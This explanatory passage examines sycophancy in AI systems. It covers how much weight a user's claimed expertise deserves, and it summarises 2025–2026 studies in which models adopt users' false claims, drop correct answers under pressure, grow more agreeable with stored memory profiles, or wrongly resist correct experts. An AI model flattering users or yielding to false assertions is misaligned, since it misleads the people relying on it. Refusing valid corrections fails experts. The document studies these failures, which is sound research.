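A credential can justify a larger change in the assistant's confidence, but anyone can claim one. Suppose that 10% of users are experts who are right 95% of the time, and the rest are right 70% of the time. If 80% of the experts mention their expertise and 20% of the others falsely claim it, only 31% of the people who claim expertise have it. They are right about 78% of the time, so the assistant should lower its confidence to 72% when one of them says B, compared with 79% when a non-expert does. A conversation that shows real expertise could justify a much larger change.

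A new argument differs from all of these because the assistant can check it. If the user points to a line in the data that the assistant overlooked, the assistant should look at that line, whoever the user is.

### A statistician who defends the mistake

Suppose the user who wrote that a p-value of 0.03 means a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true now replies, "I'm a statistician, and that is what it means." The definition of a p-value is settled, so the assistant might start out 99.9% sure that the claim is wrong. Even if it believed that the user was a statistician and assumed that statisticians are right 95% of the time, its confidence would fall only to 98.1%.

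That still gives the credential too much weight, because general accuracy is a poor guide to a question that specialists often get wrong. Suppose 95% of statisticians would defend the claim if it were true, and half would defend it if it were false. The user's defence then lowers the assistant's confidence that the claim is false only to 99.8%.

The assistant can still use the credential to decide how to explain the error. For example, it could write: "A p-value is P(data at least this extreme | H₀). To get P(H₀ | data) you also need a prior. Which one are you using?" This corrects the claim without explaining p-values from scratch, and the question invites the user to explain their reasoning.

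An expert user who says that a p-value of 0.03 means a 3% chance that a drug makes no difference might have an argument for it. With normally distributed data and a prior that treats every size of effect as equally plausible, a one-sided p-value equals the probability that the true effect is zero or less. If the user makes this point, the assistant should agree with it but explain why the original claim is still wrong. A two-sided p-value of 0.03 would correspond to 1.5% in that calculation, and the user's null hypothesis was that the drug makes no difference at all, not that its effect is zero or less.

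### What happens when users claim expertise

Experiments suggest that language models follow users' false claims too readily, but that a user's claim to expertise has little effect on how often they do so. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced changed the rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model.

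*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) offers several reasons why that test may have missed an effect. The test described skill levels instead of recognised professions, and it paired the descriptions with questions at random, so a novice in statistics might give an opinion about quantum computing. Models may also discount what users say about themselves.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, avoided the problem of mismatched subjects. They gave 14 open models 42,608 factual questions, each with a right or wrong suggestion from the user. The user claimed to be an expert in the area, an expert in a different area, or not an expert. The models' accuracy differed by at most 2 percentage points across these versions.

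Other wording had a much larger effect. Models followed a confident user more often than a hesitant one. When the prompt used "we think" and "what do we think" to present a wrong answer as shared, accuracy fell by 29 points to 28%. Seo and colleagues caution that this wording may change the task, since the model could take it as an instruction to continue from an agreed answer.

A model can ignore users' credentials and still be sycophantic. Wrong claims from self-declared non-experts swayed these models nearly as much as the same claims from self-declared experts, and both lowered accuracy.

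Credentials have more effect when the prompt attributes an answer to somebody else. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, used 308 multiple-choice medical cases and changed only the seniority of the clinician who gave an answer. These are the shares of cases in which the model switched to the clinician's answer when the two differed:

| Model | Medical student | Resident | Attending physician | Specialist in the field |
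|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 14.4% |

In another test, the prompt stated that a physician had been right in all nine earlier cases and the model in none. GPT-4o switched to the physician's answer in 18.8% of cases, compared with 5.4% without a record. If the record were true, switching nearly every time would have been justified, so GPT-4o either treated the record as unreliable or gave it too little weight. Zhu and colleagues instead present the result as a sign that models are easy to persuade.

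Valid explanations influenced GPT-4o more than the user's rank did. It corrected 58.0% of its errors when a medical student gave the correct answer with a valid explanation, but 36.4% when a specialist gave the correct answer alone. However, plausible explanations that the researchers had fabricated for wrong answers overturned about 30% of initially correct decisions. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), every model configuration also did worse when the prompt included a wrong answer with a justification. An assistant therefore has to check the user's argument, because offering an argument is no better evidence that an answer is right than having a credential.

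### When changing an answer helps

An assistant that is usually right has to be selective about when it changes its answers. Suppose it has answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions and got 900 right. If it abandons 5% of its right answers under pressure, it loses 45. To make up for that, it has to correct at least 45 of its 100 wrong answers, so it must be at least nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

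In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) give the general rule that changing answers raises accuracy only if wrong answers are changed at more than a/(1 − a) times the rate of right ones, where a is the share of answers that are right at first. They tested five models on 1,989 questions from medicine, science and law, with the relevant evidence in the prompt. After each answer, they told the model that another assistant, specialised in the field, disagreed, but gave no reason.

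Accuracy fell for all five models, by between 1.9 and 16.1 points. All of them changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but not by enough to prevent the drop. GPT-4o-mini changed 16.9% of its correct answers when the other assistant was a specialist and 10.0% when it was anonymous. Tang and Lin also tested four newer models on a smaller set of questions, and only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to avoid losing accuracy.

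The "specialist" in this test disagreed with every answer, right or wrong, so its disagreement was not evidence that an answer was wrong. A model couldn't detect this, and giving some weight to a specialist would be reasonable in ordinary use. The result still shows how an assistant responds when someone challenges everything it says, as a stubborn user might.

### Refusing to believe real experts

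An assistant that never changes its mind avoids sycophancy but fails people who know more than it does. In the earlier example, the user who is right 95% of the time disagrees with the assistant on 140 of the 1,000 questions and is right on 95 of those, so an assistant that always kept its answer would be wrong in about two-thirds of the disagreements. Explaining the basics again after each correction would also be condescending.

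Zhu and colleagues found signs of this with junior clinicians. When a medical student gave the correct answer without a reason, GPT-4o's accuracy was 3.2 percentage points lower than with no advice, and Claude Sonnet 5's was 4.2 points lower. These differences amount to about 10 and 13 of the 308 cases, so they could partly be due to chance. But correct advice should have raised accuracy, even if the models gave a student's opinion little weight.

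Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy about facts is a useful behavior taken too far. A model has to revise its answers when it receives new information, but it becomes sycophantic when it gives a user's assertion more weight than the evidence justifies.

Researchers tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic by giving them claims that supported wrong answers. The models followed credible outside sources more often than they followed users, and they followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer barely changed how often they deferred to the user's false belief. This suggests that trying to please the user in the conversation explains little of the deference, though training for approval could still have produced it.

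Models that resisted users also resisted better sources. In one comparison, half the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had got right, and half were correct answers to questions it had got wrong:

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the user's suggestion | 21% | 78% |
| Adopted a reliable source's suggestion | 27% | 98% |

Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly everything from the reliable source, including wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly on its own. Claude Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it accepted at most 54% of the source's correct suggestions, even assuming it rejected every wrong one.

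Instructions against sycophancy had a similar side effect. In the recent models, the drop in deference to users correlated at 0.87 with the drop in deference to reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues then took two small open models and switched off the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers in each. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

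A test for sycophancy should therefore include users who are right. If developers measure only how often a model gives in to false claims, a model that ignores everyone will get the best score.

### How an accepted error becomes a record of knowledge

Sycophancy also damages the expertise estimate. Suppose an assistant gives a user a 60% chance of understanding p-values, and the user makes two false statements about them. With the guess rate of 0.2 and slip rate of 0.1 from the earlier examples, the estimate depends on how the assistant marks those statements:

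| | Marked as wrong | Accepted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Before the statements | 60% | 60% |
| After the first | 16% | 87% |
| After the second | 2% | 97% |

In the second case, the estimate has passed 90%, the threshold above which the assistant in the earlier example leaves out explanations. The assistant therefore stops explaining p-values to someone who almost certainly misunderstands them. The user then has fewer chances to notice the error, and the assistant may accept the next false statement more easily because it seems to come from an expert.

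Giving in to users may also make their reports of their own expertise less accurate. *SWAY* (2026) cites research in which agreement from models made people more confident in their beliefs without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. If an assistant praises a user's mistake, the user will probably claim to understand the subject the next time the assistant asks.

Developers might not notice this in their data. If the assistant also grades the user's later answers, it will accept more errors as correct, and its estimate of 97% will look well calibrated. To check the estimate, developers need an independent grader that sees the question and the answer but not the user's profile or the argument that followed.

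During a conversation, it would also help if the assistant judged whether a statement is true before considering who made it, and only then updated its estimate of the user's expertise. If it ends an argument politely without being persuaded, it should record that the disagreement is unresolved, not that the user was right.

### Memory and personal profiles

Errors in an estimate last longer if the assistant stores them, and stored information about a user can make the assistant more likely to agree with them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided the writer was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest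 the writer had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with a memory profile | Change with the full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

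The effect is not universal, and knowledge of the user can't explain all of it. Conversations unrelated to the student raised the figure by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts with memory profiles also told the models to personalise their answers, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the student.

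These were moral judgements, which differ from factual errors like the one about the p-value. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, included factual errors in a test of 1,700 items based on long conversations with 20 users. When they added memory systems to six models, overall scores fell by 26.2% to 61.1%. But about three-quarters of the items tested for repetitive answers or irrelevant personal details. The scores for resisting false factual claims come from 100 items, and 100 is complete resistance:

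| Model | Without memory | With memory (range across four systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 37.8 to 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.6 | 55.8 to 62.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.4 | 52.1 to 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 40.8 to 56.9 |

Chance is unlikely to explain drops this large, though the models are old or small. Hu and colleagues also had a language model write false claims related to each user's profile to invite agreement, so ordinary questions would probably produce smaller drops.

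In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined whether particular kinds of user cause sycophancy. They took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and tried each with 20 different sets of personal information. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three-quarters of the sets led to a sycophantic answer. Sycophancy was specific to a few profiles, meaning no more than a quarter of the sets, for only 5.5% of the questions.

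The content of the profiles still affected the answers. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. The models seem to have a general tendency to agree, and the profile determines which view they agree with.

Asking a model to first consider whether it needed the personal information helped only partly. GPT-5.4 Mini's score for resisting sycophancy rose from 20 to 48 out of 100, compared with 99.5 when it had no personal information. The score depended on how far an answer moved from a general one towards the user's preferences, so it favoured answers written without a profile.

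A larger comparison, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found smaller effects. It counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim needed to be challenged or qualified. Placing the user's profile directly before the question raised the failure rate by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Somebody else's profile had little effect.

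None of these four studies tested whether a stored estimate of expertise affects an assistant's correction of a factual error. Developers could test this by adding "the user is a statistician" to an assistant's memory and checking whether the assistant still corrects the sentence about the p-value. They should also check whether it accepts a valid correction from the same user.

### Whether people's preferences teach models to agree

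Companies train assistants partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. A common explanation of sycophancy is that people choose the answer that agrees with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by having a language model rate how strongly the answers in three public datasets agreed with the user. For each dataset, they subtracted the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

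| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

People preferred agreement only slightly overall, and often when the user was right. This weakens the idea that people simply reward flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these choices, so even a weak preference might have a larger effect after training. A model could also learn to agree in general from examples where agreement was correct.

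Automated judges may also lead models to give in to users. In the same study, a language model wrote marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy. Its instructions for supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user's position, although the researchers hadn't asked for that. The researchers then used such instructions to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The trained model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the judge rewarded these values and in 36.9% when the judge rewarded their opposites.

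The researchers had picked 20 values that were likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random gave mixed results. Still, a developer who rewards an assistant for "respecting the user's expertise" should check that the judge doesn't treat every correction as disrespect.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish and periodically revise guidelines for how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells its models to help users without flattering them or always agreeing with them. The facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it, and a model should not change its position just to agree. If a request is unclear, the model should ask a question or state its assumptions.

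In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic rules out sycophancy and flattery. It also warns against condescension about people's ability to handle information and make their own decisions, and against guessing a user's age from inconclusive signs. Anthropic does allow expertise to affect what Claude will discuss. For example, Claude may answer a question about maximum drug doses more freely if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while bearing in mind that people sometimes pretend to be doctors.

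Neither company gives a formula for how much a user's claim should change an answer. On the p-value, though, both sets of guidelines support giving the self-described statistician the same correction as anyone else and considering any counterargument fairly.
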